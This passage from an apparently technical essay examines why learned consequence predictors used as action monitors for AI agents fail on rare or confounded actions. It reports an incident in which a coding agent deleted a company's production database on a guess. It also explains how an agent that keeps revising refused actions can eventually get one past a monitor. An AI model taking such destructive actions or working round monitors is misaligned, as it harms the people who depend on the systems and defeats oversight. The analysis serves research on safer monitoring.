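# Learned consequence predictors as monitors, and their weakness on rare actions

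## How a monitor judges actions by predicting their consequences

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, calling other companies' services or moving a robot arm. Some of these actions cause irreversible damage. An action monitor is a separate system that checks each action before it runs, then passes it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. One way to check an action is to predict its consequences and judge whether they are acceptable. The prediction comes from a consequence predictor, a model trained to predict what will follow from a proposed action in a given situation.

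Many consequence predictors are world models, which predict the environment's next state and often its states many steps ahead. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define such a model formally. The model compresses everything observed so far into an internal state, takes a candidate action, and returns a probability distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and events such as the end of the task. They also point out that a wrong forecast can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

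Consequence predictors learn largely from logs of past behaviour, which contain mostly ordinary actions and few of the unusual ones that people install monitors to catch.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

A hypothetical company uses an agent to keep its servers running. The agent reads error reports, restarts services, changes settings and allocates storage, and its log now holds one million steps. In twenty of those steps, it deleted a data volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its records. All twenty were test volumes that nobody needed any more. The agent now proposes to delete the volume that holds the live customer database.

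The monitor receives the situation s (the task, the recent steps, whatever it can read of the system's current state) and the proposed action a. The predictor turns this pair into a distribution over outcomes. To get from there to a single number, the monitor can weight each outcome by how bad it would be and add up:

harm(s, a) = Σ P(outcome | s, a) × cost(outcome)

Suppose a deletion has three possible outcomes: nobody misses the data (harm 0), the service goes down for an hour (harm 10), or the data are permanently lost (harm 1,000). The predictor gives them probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, so the harm score is 0.2 + 10 = 10.2. If the monitor allows anything below 1, blocks anything above 50 and escalates the rest, it sends the deletion to a person for approval. If the predictor had instead put permanent loss at 0.01% and left the outage at 2%, the score would be 0.3 and the deletion would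 go through. The decision depends on whether the predicted probability of permanent loss is 1% or 0.01%, and small probabilities are the hardest for a predictor to learn from a log.

Systems differ in how they compute the score. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) computes two scores from the predicted next state, one for immediate hazard and one for risk accumulated over the run. If the hazard score reaches one threshold, the monitor outputs BLOCK. Otherwise, it outputs HOLD if a score combining hazard and accumulated risk reaches a second threshold, and PASS if not. *DreamGuard* calibrates both thresholds on safe runs, which is a sensible way to limit false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many hazards the monitor will miss. Other designs, such as *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), have a language model write the forecast in words and derive the score from the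 safety policies it expects the action to violate.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of a forecast. It can be shown to the agent as advice, which the agent may ignore, or used as a gate that allows or blocks actions, as in an action monitor. When the monitor in the paper's set-up refuses an action, the agent must propose a revised one, which is then checked in turn.

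### Why predict at all?

The simpler alternative to predicting an action's consequences is to classify the action using only current information. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reads the user's instruction, the current screen state and the candidate action, then labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Chen and colleagues call such guardrails reactive. Reactive guardrails can work fairly well on actions whose harm is immediate and visible, such as following a phishing link.

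These monitors struggle with delayed harm. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes log files. Nothing breaks, and freeing disk space even looks helpful, until a later audit needs the logs to trace who did what. They also observed that an agent setting up a Python project might change the Python version for the whole machine. The project then runs, but the system's package manager and other critical services stop working because they relied on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. Each step is routine office work, but together they publish a confidential document.

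Classifiers and consequence predictors overlap. Both take the same situation and action as input, and a classifier trained on whether harm eventually followed is a consequence predictor with a single yes-or-no outcome. DreamGuard is close to this, since part of its training uses labels that mark the steps leading up to a hazard. Both approaches differ more from hand-written rules. A rule such as "No deletion of a live volume without a person's approval" requires no data on past deletions and works on the first attempt. A learned predictor can catch harms that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it depends on experience.

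A deletion in April 2026 shows how much a forecast may need to account for. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume at the cloud provider Railway, guessing that this would affect only the staging environment, a test copy of the system. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production volume, which the company's founder said also held the backups.

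*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account by Abdelwahab, explains that someone who deleted the same volume from the company's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data and, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported, extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, so the same command became reversible. To predict the outcome, a monitor would have needed information about which environment the volume served, where the backups were, and what Railway's deletion policy was at the time.

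### What a log covers

The logging policy is the rule or habit, human or machine, that chose the actions in the training data. In the invented company, it is the agent's behaviour together with the staff's instructions and restrictions. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Each record holds a situation, an action, the result, and the propensity, which is the probability that the logging policy chooses that action in that situation. The support of the logging policy is the set of situation-action pairs with propensity above zero.

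Propensity is defined for an action in a particular situation, so an action's average frequency in the log can be misleading. Deletions make up one step in 50,000 of the company's log. But when a ticket asks the agent to retire an unused test volume, the agent deletes it almost every time, so the propensity is close to 1. When the volume holds live customer data, company rules forbid deletion and the propensity is 0. An action is off-policy if the logging policy would seldom or never have chosen it in that situation, so the same command can be routine for one agent and off-policy for another.

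*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) states that logged data contain no information about the results of actions that the logging policy never chose, which is the case for any pair with zero propensity. Sachdeva and colleagues call these gaps "blind spots". A supported action, meaning one with nonzero propensity, can also be missing from the log. If the logging policy picks an action once in ten million steps, a million-step log has about a 90% chance of containing no instance of it.

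Rare, unsupported and dangerous are separate properties of an action. Renewing a security certificate every other year is rare, supported and harmless. Restarting the payment service at a busy hour is dangerous, but if the agent has done it thousands of times, sometimes with bad results, the log covers it well and a predictor should handle it. Listing the storage in a region where the company owns nothing may be unsupported, but it is harmless. A monitor that treated rare actions as dangerous would raise needless alerts about certificate renewals.

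Deleting the live database is the troublesome combination, and it is easy to miss because the log contains deletions and thousands of steps that involve the live database, but never the two together. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this type of gap, in which states and actions are individually familiar but their combinations are scarce in the training data. In one of their training tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target, and whenever the agent is far from the block, the recorded action moves the agent closer to it. A model trained on those recordings did badly on a task that required steering around the block, even though the movements themselves were familiar.

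Their explanation matters for monitors. Where the situation nearly determines the action, a model can fit the log without using the action at all. It learns

P(next state | s) = Σ π(a | s) × P(next state | s, a),

where π is the logging policy, and it returns this average whatever action it receives. In the company's case, a predictor with this fault, asked about deleting the live database, would forecast what usually happens to the live database on a normal afternoon. Which is nothing much.

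### What followed, and what would follow

Coverage is only half the problem. A predictor fitted to a log learns

P(outcome | s, a),

the frequency of each outcome among logged cases where the situation was s and the logging policy chose a. A monitor wants

P(outcome | s, do(a)),

the frequency of each outcome if someone or something imposes a in situation s, whatever the logging policy would have done. The do() notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and a forecast of this type is an interventional prediction. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that world models ordinarily estimate the plain conditional probability.

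The gap between the two comes from the reasons behind the logged choices. In the invented company, engineers requested each of the twenty deletions only after asking in a chat channel whether anyone still needed the data. The log records the deletions and the absence of harm afterward, but not the chat. An agent that deletes a volume on a hunch has skipped the step that made those deletions safe, and the predictor cannot detect the omission. Statisticians call the resulting bias confounding.

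*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses two boat examples to show when a model can learn an action's effect from a log. In the first, an autopilot steers from the same camera that feeds the model, with some random variation. Its choices carry no hidden information, so the model can learn the rudder's true effect. In the second, a skipper feels a current that the camera can't show and steers against it. The log then shows a hard turn of the wheel while the boat goes straight ahead, and a model could conclude that the wheel does very little.

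Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists the conditions under which the two probabilities are equal:

- Consistency: the outcome recorded after action a is the outcome that a itself produces.
- Conditional exchangeability: once the recorded situation is known, the choice of action carries no further information about how each option would have turned out.
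- Positivity, which other authors call overlap: every action to be judged has a propensity above zero in the situation at hand.

*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, proves the same equality for one-step predictions under closely related assumptions, but only for supported pairs. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that a generic model trained on logs can learn the right interventional distribution without any causal machinery, provided its input includes the full state, no unobserved factor affects both action and outcome, and the data cover the relevant cases.

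Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, think the conditions hold for logs from fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot set-ups, where the log captures what the controller knew. They consider such cases less common than the literature implies. Software agents could come fairly close to meeting the conditions, since a developer can record every prompt and tool result the agent received, but information missing from the log, such as messages in the engineers' chat channel, can still violate them.

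When the conditions fail, collecting more logs of the same kind won't determine what an action does. Yu proves this even assuming unlimited data and perfect training. If the logging policy never takes an action, two different worlds can produce identical logs even though the action has different effects in each. The same can happen when every action has some chance of being taken but the log omits something that influenced both the choice and the result.

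### The claim to be tested

The claim is that a monitor built on a learned consequence predictor is least reliable on the unusual actions where its judgment matters most.

1. Too few examples. The log holds little or nothing about the action in the situation at hand. Even if deletions like the logged ones destroyed needed data one time in a hundred, a run of twenty harmless deletions would still turn up about 82% of the time.

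2. Misleading examples. The records that do exist reflect the reasons for which someone chose the action, as with the engineers who asked around first.

3. Missing outcomes. If a reviewer or an earlier monitor refused a deletion, the log shows the request and the refusal, and nobody learns what the deletion would have done.

Average accuracy can hide failures on rare actions. A predictor that got all twenty deletions wrong and everything else right would score 99.998%. Zhao and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in recorded runs of software and household agents. Models with fairly strong overall accuracy had limited recall, meaning they flagged too small a share of the risky cases.

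The predictor can also learn from data other than the company's log. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the text used to train large language models is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. A predictor built on such a model has probably been trained on many accounts of people deleting the wrong database, but it still lacks information about where this company keeps its backups.

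## Why training on ordinary behaviour leaves rare actions poorly predicted

A consequence predictor learns by reducing its average error over the log. Each record counts once, so for a long log that average comes close to

average error = Σ P(s) × π(a | s) × error(s, a),

where π is the logging policy and the sum runs over all situations s and actions a. An error counts in proportion to how often the logging policy met that situation and chose that action. The formula has no term for how much damage the action can do.

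If an action makes up one step in 100,000, a predictor that gets its consequences wrong every time adds only 0.00001 to its average error rate. If service restarts make up a tenth of the log, correcting one in 10,000 restart forecasts would lower the average as much as correcting every forecast about the rare action. Many predictors train on log loss instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, but the rare action still adds little to the average. If the predictor gives a probability of 0.01% to what then happens, the loss on that step is about 9.2, which at one step in 100,000 adds 0.00009 to the average.

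A very large model can in principle fit both common and rare records, so the weighting matters most when capacity or training time is limited. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, measured how decisions get worse as the relevant actions become rarer in the training data. Their world model generates a short video of what each candidate action would do, and a planner uses the videos to choose an action. In the training clips, the logging policy mostly took a default action and departed from it in 25%, 5% or 0.5% of cases. The test scenes required the other actions. They scored the planner by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average result of choosing at random. Regret was 0.13 with 25% departures, 0.26 with 5%, and 0.69 with 0.5%.

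Video quality did not reveal the ordinary model's weakness. On clips of logged actions, its videos were more realistic than those from the researchers' corrected method, yet its regret was 3.1 times as high.

One possible fix is to give rare records more weight in training. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks on a table, this reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 at 5% departures but had no effect at 0.5%. It helped at 0.5% in two other settings, but in a third, where an arm pushes a block, it made decisions worse at the two higher levels. Reweighting makes better use of existing records, but it also amplifies their noise and cannot help when an action is absent from them.

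Measuring a monitor by its accuracy gives rare actions little weight, just as training does. When one action in 1,000 is risky, a monitor that always outputs "safe" is 99.9% accurate. A second monitor that flags 90% of risky actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would miss 10 risky actions and raise 999 false alarms over 100,000 actions. Its accuracy is only 99.0%, even though it is far more useful. Recall, the share of risky actions flagged, shows the difference: it is 0% for the first monitor and 90% for the second. Reports should also include the number of false alarms, since reviewers would have to sort through 999 of them to find 90 risky actions.

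### What a handful of records can rule out

Suppose the log contains ten deletions and none did any harm. If the true rate of harm is p, ten harmless deletions in a row have probability (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the data still allow at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten clean deletions are therefore compatible with a harm rate of about one in four. The twenty in the hypothetical company's log lower the limit to 14%. For larger numbers, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records.

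That is far too coarse for the monitor described earlier, whose decision about a deletion depended on whether the probability of permanent loss was 1% or 0.01%. It takes about 300 harmless deletions to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%.

Even these figures overstate how informative the log is, because they hold only if the next deletion resembles the recorded ones. The log contains no deletions of the live customer database, so it is consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 100% for that action.

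The predictor will output a number even for an action it has rarely or never seen. *Counterfactual World Models* gives the example of a boat's autopilot that never turns hard, and a model trained on its log that must then forecast a hard turn. The model extrapolates from gentle turns, and the log contains no hard turns to check the forecast against.

### Predictors that ignore the action

A predictor can also do worse than extrapolate badly: as the Push-T example showed, it can fit the log without using the action. Nam and colleagues make this exact for the extreme case in which the situation fully determines the logged action, so that a = π(s). Write T(s, a) for the true next state. Training only ever checks the predictor on pairs of the form (s, π(s)), so consider the predictor

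T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s)).

This predictor and the true model both have zero training error, so we can't use the log to choose between them.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) proves a matching result for predictors that forecast only success or failure, which is closer to what a monitor needs. For every such predictor that uses the action, there is another that ignores it and fits the data equally well. Yu shows that when a predictor that ignores the action is used to predict the outcomes of other actions, it has an error that no further fitting can remove, as long as the actions differ in their effects.

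These proofs show that a predictor can ignore the action. Nam and colleagues tested whether predictors do so in practice, with mixed results. They built eight variants of four standard control tasks, each with a new goal, and checked statistically that only the combinations of states and actions were unusual.

To test how sensitive one model, LeWorldModel, was to the action, they held the situation fixed, replaced the logged action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in situations where the expert's goal had left little choice of action. They acknowledge that low sensitivity doesn't prove a forecast is wrong, but it is what one would expect from their derivation.

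They also used the models to plan. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on Push-T, the block-pushing task used for training, and on three variants of it. The first three models work from images, while the last receives the exact positions of the objects.

| Model | Push-T | Avoid the block | Push block to a new pose | Push block away from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 | 56.7 |
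| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 | 50.7 |
| Exact-position predictor | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 81.3 |

The exact-position predictor learned from the same one-sided behaviour as LeWorldModel and has the same type of architecture, yet it steered around the block every time. The bias in the log therefore didn't force it to ignore the action, and at least part of LeWorldModel's difficulty must come from how it represents the images. The Sensorimotor World Model also did well at avoiding the block. It is additionally trained to infer the action taken between two successive states, which makes it less likely to discard information about actions.

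All four models did worse when the task involved pushing the block in unfamiliar ways, and neither advantage was enough to prevent this. The exact-position predictor's one-step forecasting error was 476 times as large on the new-pose task as on Push-T. The ratio is so large partly because the original error was tiny, and planning success fell by a more modest 22 percentage points.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a related failure in robot world models trained on expert demonstrations. When actions departed from those demonstrations, the models generated motion that didn't match the command, or incoherent images.

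More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, relate a model's responsiveness to a property of the data. They define a score for how much knowing the action improves the model's forecasts, and prove that it cannot exceed

I(A; S′ | S),

the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′ given the current state S. This quantity says how much the action tells you about what comes next, once you know the situation. When the situation always fixes the action, it is zero.

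Bateman and colleagues read the theorem as a limit on any model trained on the data. This reading is slightly stronger than what the theorem proves, because both sides of the inequality refer to the same mix of situations and actions. As they acknowledge, a model whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the environment could still respond correctly to actions outside that mix.

In experiments on Push-T, a block-pushing task, extra expert data helped very little. The score measured how well a model tracked the pusher's position while an imperfect imitation of the expert controlled the pusher. Increasing the training data from 3,000 expert episodes to 300,000 raised the score from 0.267 to 0.275. Adding just 500 episodes to the original 3,000, collected by an algorithm that searches for informative variations in the action, raised it to 0.485. The gain from those 500 episodes was smaller under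 a policy that pushed the block away from its goal, and in that test the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes was still better at tracking the block itself.

### Where a large world model goes wrong

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studied these failures across a much wider range of tasks. Its dataset, MMBench2, holds 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including walking, robot manipulation and arcade games. The data mixes expert behaviour with random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions and human keyboard play. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten.

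The model compresses each image into a code, predicts the next code from the action, and turns that code back into an image. Hansen and Wang found a different type of failure at each stage. In "perceptual" hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before predicting anything, for instance by replacing an unfamiliar maze's walls with those of a maze from training. In "action-marginalized" hallucination, the prediction looks plausible but hardly depends on the action. "Scene-diverging" hallucination appears over many steps, when the model predicts something impossible, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point.

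They detect the second type by shuffling actions among the recordings in a batch and dividing the model's resulting error by its error with the correct actions. If the ratio is below 1.1, they count the model as ignoring the action. A developer could run much the same check on a monitor for software agents by replacing "delete this volume" with "list this volume" and seeing whether the forecast changes.

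Hansen and Wang argue that all three failures come mainly from poor coverage. On four tasks, they mapped how often each position appeared in the recordings and how strongly the model showed signs of error there. The signs were strongest at positions that rarely appeared, especially around the edges of the explored area.

A sampling experiment supports them more directly. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the model further while drawing equally from every task, and the shuffling ratio rose by 0.29. When the part that predicts the next code kept the usual frame-by-frame sampling for the same number of extra steps, the ratio rose by only 0.02. Both runs used the same recordings, so the improvement came from changing how often each one was sampled.

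Hansen and Wang also looked for signals that could reveal an error at run time, before anyone knows the true outcome. The first is how much the predicted code changes when it is converted into an image and back. The second is how much the estimate is still moving in the later steps of the process, since the model forms each prediction by removing noise in several steps. The third is how much predictions vary when the model repeats them from different random noise. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes inflate all three.

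Across 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with forecast quality. The signals also detected tasks on which the model ignored actions, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89, and scenes that diverged, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5.

Those last figures are less impressive than they look, because the amount of motion alone reached 0.93. The AUROC results also compare whole tasks, while a monitor has to judge single actions. Kim and colleagues caution that generative models can be confident far from their data, where a warning would be most useful. The number of frames recorded for a task barely predicted failure, at 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging scenes, so a developer can't judge coverage from the size of the log.

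Hansen and Wang adapted the model to the ten tasks it had never seen, using 50 recorded runs per task, and scored a planner that used the model on a scale from 0 to 1. Without new data, the planner scored 0.276. Its score rose to 0.325 with runs chosen to provoke the first error signal and to 0.362 with runs by an expert or a person, but fell to 0.228 with runs of random actions. With only three test episodes per task, small differences mean little, but the choice of runs clearly mattered.

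All of this took place in simulators, where bad actions do no real harm. The hypothetical company can't repeatedly delete its customer database to observe the consequences.

### Searching until something passes

So far the proposed action has been a given. In practice the agent chooses it, and if the monitor refuses, the agent tries something else, as in the gate that Zhao and colleagues tested. Suppose the agent makes 20 harmful proposals in the course of a task, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

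1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

To keep the overall risk at 5%, the monitor would have to pass no more than about 0.26% of harmful proposals.

The total risk depends partly on the assumption that the attempts are independent. Twenty rewordings of the same deletion will probably get nearly the same forecast, which brings the total risk back towards 5%. But an agent that learns why the monitor refused, and changes exactly that, can do better than chance at getting through. Revision is also useful, since the agent may come back with a safe plan, such as copying the data first. The worst case is a task that has no safe solution. Every approval is then a mistake, and the longer the agent keeps trying, the more likely it is to get one, even if it has no intention to deceive.

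Rare actions make this worse because the predictor's errors on them are large and go in both directions. The monitor blocks an action if the predictor overestimates its harm, but allows it if the predictor underestimates the harm. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect in planning, where optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically.

Researchers met this problem years ago in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent from a fixed log without letting it try anything. Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. A standard update moves this value towards

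r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over every possible next action a′. Some of those actions never appear in the log, so their values are guesses. If one guess is much too high, the maximum selects it, and the update copies the mistake into the value of the earlier situation. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, be disappointed and correct its estimate. An agent with only a log never finds out.

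Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error. They showed that standard methods of the time, including DQN and DDPG, could not learn from data uncorrelated with their current behaviour. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* used the term "bootstrapping error" for the error that arises when updates build on the values of actions outside the training data.

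Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to keep the agent's actions close to those in the log. A generative model suggests actions similar to those recorded in the situation, and the agent picks from these. Later methods instead lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. A monitor could similarly refuse every action that its log doesn't cover, but it would then refuse harmless ones too.

In one test by Kim and colleagues, extra search did little damage beyond what poor coverage had already done. When the logging policy had departed from its default in 5% of clips, letting the planner consider 128 actions instead of 16 lowered regret from 0.45 to 0.30. At 0.5%, regret rose from 0.75 to 0.77. Averaging 16 forecasts for each action instead of using one did not solve the problem at 0.5% either, because averaging reduces random variation but not systematic error. However, the planner in this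 test was looking for good actions and had no monitor to get past.

### Rare actions that a predictor gets right

An action can be new to the log and still be easy to predict. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the predictors with exact positions kept or improved their planning success on all four variants that involved no contact with objects. A command to move left shifts the pusher to the left wherever the block happens to be. The next position is then the sum of a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the action,

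next position = f(s) + g(a),

and a model that has learned both parts can handle combinations it has never seen. Contact breaks this pattern, because the effect of the same push depends on where and at what angle it meets the block.

Nam and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which each feature of the next state depends on only a few features of the present state and action. A full combination may then be new even though every small group of inputs that matters is familiar. If the model has correctly learned the local rule for each feature, its error on the new combination is bounded by its errors on the separate rules. Nam and colleagues note that training on expert behaviour doesn't guarantee that a model will find the right rules, and the model must also recognise which rules apply, for example whether the pusher is touching the block.

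Kim and colleagues' results fit this account. In one of their tasks, a robot arm reaches for a point with nothing in the way, so the outcome changes smoothly with the action. This was the only task where collecting clips of the missing actions brought no improvement when departures were rare. The new clips helped in the version where the arm pushes a block and a slightly different action can produce a very different outcome.

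The same reasoning applies to software. If the hypothetical company's agent has restarted forty services thousands of times with the same tool, a predictor can reasonably forecast that a forty-first service, restarted for the first time, will go offline for a few seconds and then run normally. The forecast will be wrong if that service, unlike the others, keeps unsaved orders in memory, because the restart will erase them.

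A predictor trained on twenty deletions of test volumes can learn only some of the effects of deleting the live database. It can learn that the volume disappears and that programs using it stop working, because these effects are the same for any volume. But whether the customer records survive depends on what the volume held and where the backups were. Neither made any difference in the test deletions, because nobody needed the data back, so the predictor can't learn from them how these factors matter.

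## When the reason for an action distorts its recorded outcome

Doctors prescribe strong drugs mostly to people who are seriously ill. If a researcher compares patients who took a powerful heart drug with patients who did not, more of the first group may have died because their hearts were weaker to begin with. The drug can then appear to increase deaths even if it prevents them. Statisticians call this error confounding by indication, where the indication is the reason for giving a treatment. The reason for choosing an action also affects the outcome, and the record mixes that effect with the effect of the action itself.

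The same thing can happen in logs of software work. Suppose engineers switch to a standby database only when the main one is already failing. Outages will follow many of these switches, so a consequence predictor fitted to the log may forecast that switching causes outages. A monitor that relied on this forecast would block a step that prevents them. The opposite error, which is worse for safety, occurs when people take a dangerous action only after making sure nothing can go wrong, so the action looks harmless in their records.

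### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The models used information available at admission, such as age, other diseases and breathing rate, to predict who would die in hospital. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died, compared with about 11% of all patients.

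One method in the project produced rules that people could read. From one of the project's datasets, it learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

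The doctors on the project seem to have been less certain of this explanation. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the pattern was probably real and that such patients probably went to intensive care. As a second cause, they suggested that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. None of the 46 variables in the 14,199 records described the treatment a patient received, so the models could not separate the danger of asthma from the benefit of care.

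The rule correctly forecast what would happen in hospitals that kept treating asthma this way. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to decide whom to send home, because that decision takes away the care that made the rule true. Test accuracy did not reveal this problem because Cooper and colleagues drew their test patients at random from the same records. The test patients with asthma had therefore received the same care as those in the training data.

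These records also had a coverage gap because every patient was in hospital, making the propensity of home treatment zero. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged this gap and had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which is false for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but they judged such a trial unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home. More records of the same kind offered little benefit, since a neural network's error rate in their tests barely improved beyond about 3,000 training cases.

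Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew how to repair the asthma problem, for example by removing that variable or retraining without those patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other misleading patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

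Two decades later, they used the same 14,199 patients to train a model whose parts an expert can inspect and edit one by one. It again associated asthma with lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect the same cause. An expert can correct such a model by hand, and in this case it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, scoring 0.857 against 0.843. But somebody has to notice that the pattern is wrong. Although any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia, few engineers would question a forecast that a routine-looking deletion is safe.

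### Deletions that someone checked first

Suppose the hypothetical company is much larger, and its operators have deleted 10,000 volumes that held live data. Before each deletion, the operator uses a separate tool to check that a backup exists. The log records only the deletion and whether the company lost data.

The operators sometimes misread the check, so only 98% of the deleted volumes really had a backup. When there is one, a deletion loses data 1% of the time, because some backups turn out to be damaged. Without one, it loses data 90% of the time. The loss rate in the log is then

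0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 90% ≈ 2.8%.

Now an agent takes over and deletes volumes without checking. Only 40% of the volumes it deletes have a backup, so its loss rate is

0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 90% = 54.4%.

The command does the same thing to a given volume whether an operator or the agent runs it, but a predictor that fits the operators' log perfectly will underestimate the agent's loss rate by a factor of almost 20. The monitor described earlier, which counts permanent loss as a harm of 1,000, would give the deletion a score of about 28 and send it to a person, who would be told that the risk is under 3%. The correct score is 544, far above the blocking threshold of 50.

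With 10,000 deletions in the log, the 95% confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 2.5% to 3.1%. With a million, it narrows to between 2.75% and 2.81%. More examples make the estimate more precise, but it still converges on the wrong number. Giving deletions more weight in training wouldn't help either, because the weight would multiply the 9,800 deletions with a backup and the 200 without one by the same amount. *Counterfactual World Models* proves more generally that weights depending only on the situation and the action leave the ideal forecast unchanged.

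In Yu's example, a person flips a coin that the log does not record, then takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world, the outcome copies the action, while in another it copies the coin and the action has no effect. Both worlds produce the same log, in which the outcome always matches the action. If someone imposes action 1 regardless of the coin, outcome 1 follows every time in the first world but only half the time in the second. Training a larger model on a longer log would not distinguish the two worlds, but imposing a few actions could. In the second world, imposing action 1 five times would produce outcome 1 all five times only about 3% of the time.

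The log would be far more useful if it recorded the backups. Write b for whether a volume has one. The correct forecast is then

P(loss | s, do(delete)) = Σ P(loss | s, delete, b) × P(b | s),

where the sum runs over both values of b. Statisticians call this the back-door adjustment formula. A predictor fitted to the log without b uses almost the same sum, but in place of P(b | s) it has P(b | s, delete), the share of backups among the volumes that operators chose to delete. The adjustment replaces that 98% with the 40% found among the volumes the agent will delete, which gives 54.4%.

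For the formula to work, b has to cover everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If the operators also avoided deleting volumes that looked busy, the log must record which volumes looked busy. The log must also contain deletions for each value of b. About 200 deletions had no backup, which is enough to place their 90% loss rate between about 86% and 94%. If the operators had never slipped, the log would contain no deletions without a backup, so adding context to b can leave some values with no deletions. If nobody recorded which volumes had backups, an analyst can at best bound the loss rate by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the operators.

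A monitor that can check whether a volume has a backup doesn't need to average over the two cases. It can forecast 1% for a volume with a backup and 90% for one without.

### An agent's own steps as evidence

Agents take many actions in a row, and a predictor usually receives the earlier ones as part of the situation. These earlier actions can be another source of confounding. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues studied this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), looking at sequence models, such as language models, which learn to continue recorded sequences.

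Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In records of the expert's choices, the opened box always holds the prize, so a model trained on them learns that opening either box leads to a prize. When the model has to choose a box itself without knowing where the prize is, it picks one at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 50%.

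Over several steps, the error can grow. Let θ be the hidden fact that the expert knew. In the simplest case, a model that treats the actions so far as evidence about θ computes

P(θ | actions, results) ∝ P(θ) × Π π(aᵢ | θ) × P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the action at step i, oᵢ is its result, and Π means that the factors for all the steps are multiplied together. For actions chosen without knowledge of θ, the term π(aᵢ | θ) has to go:

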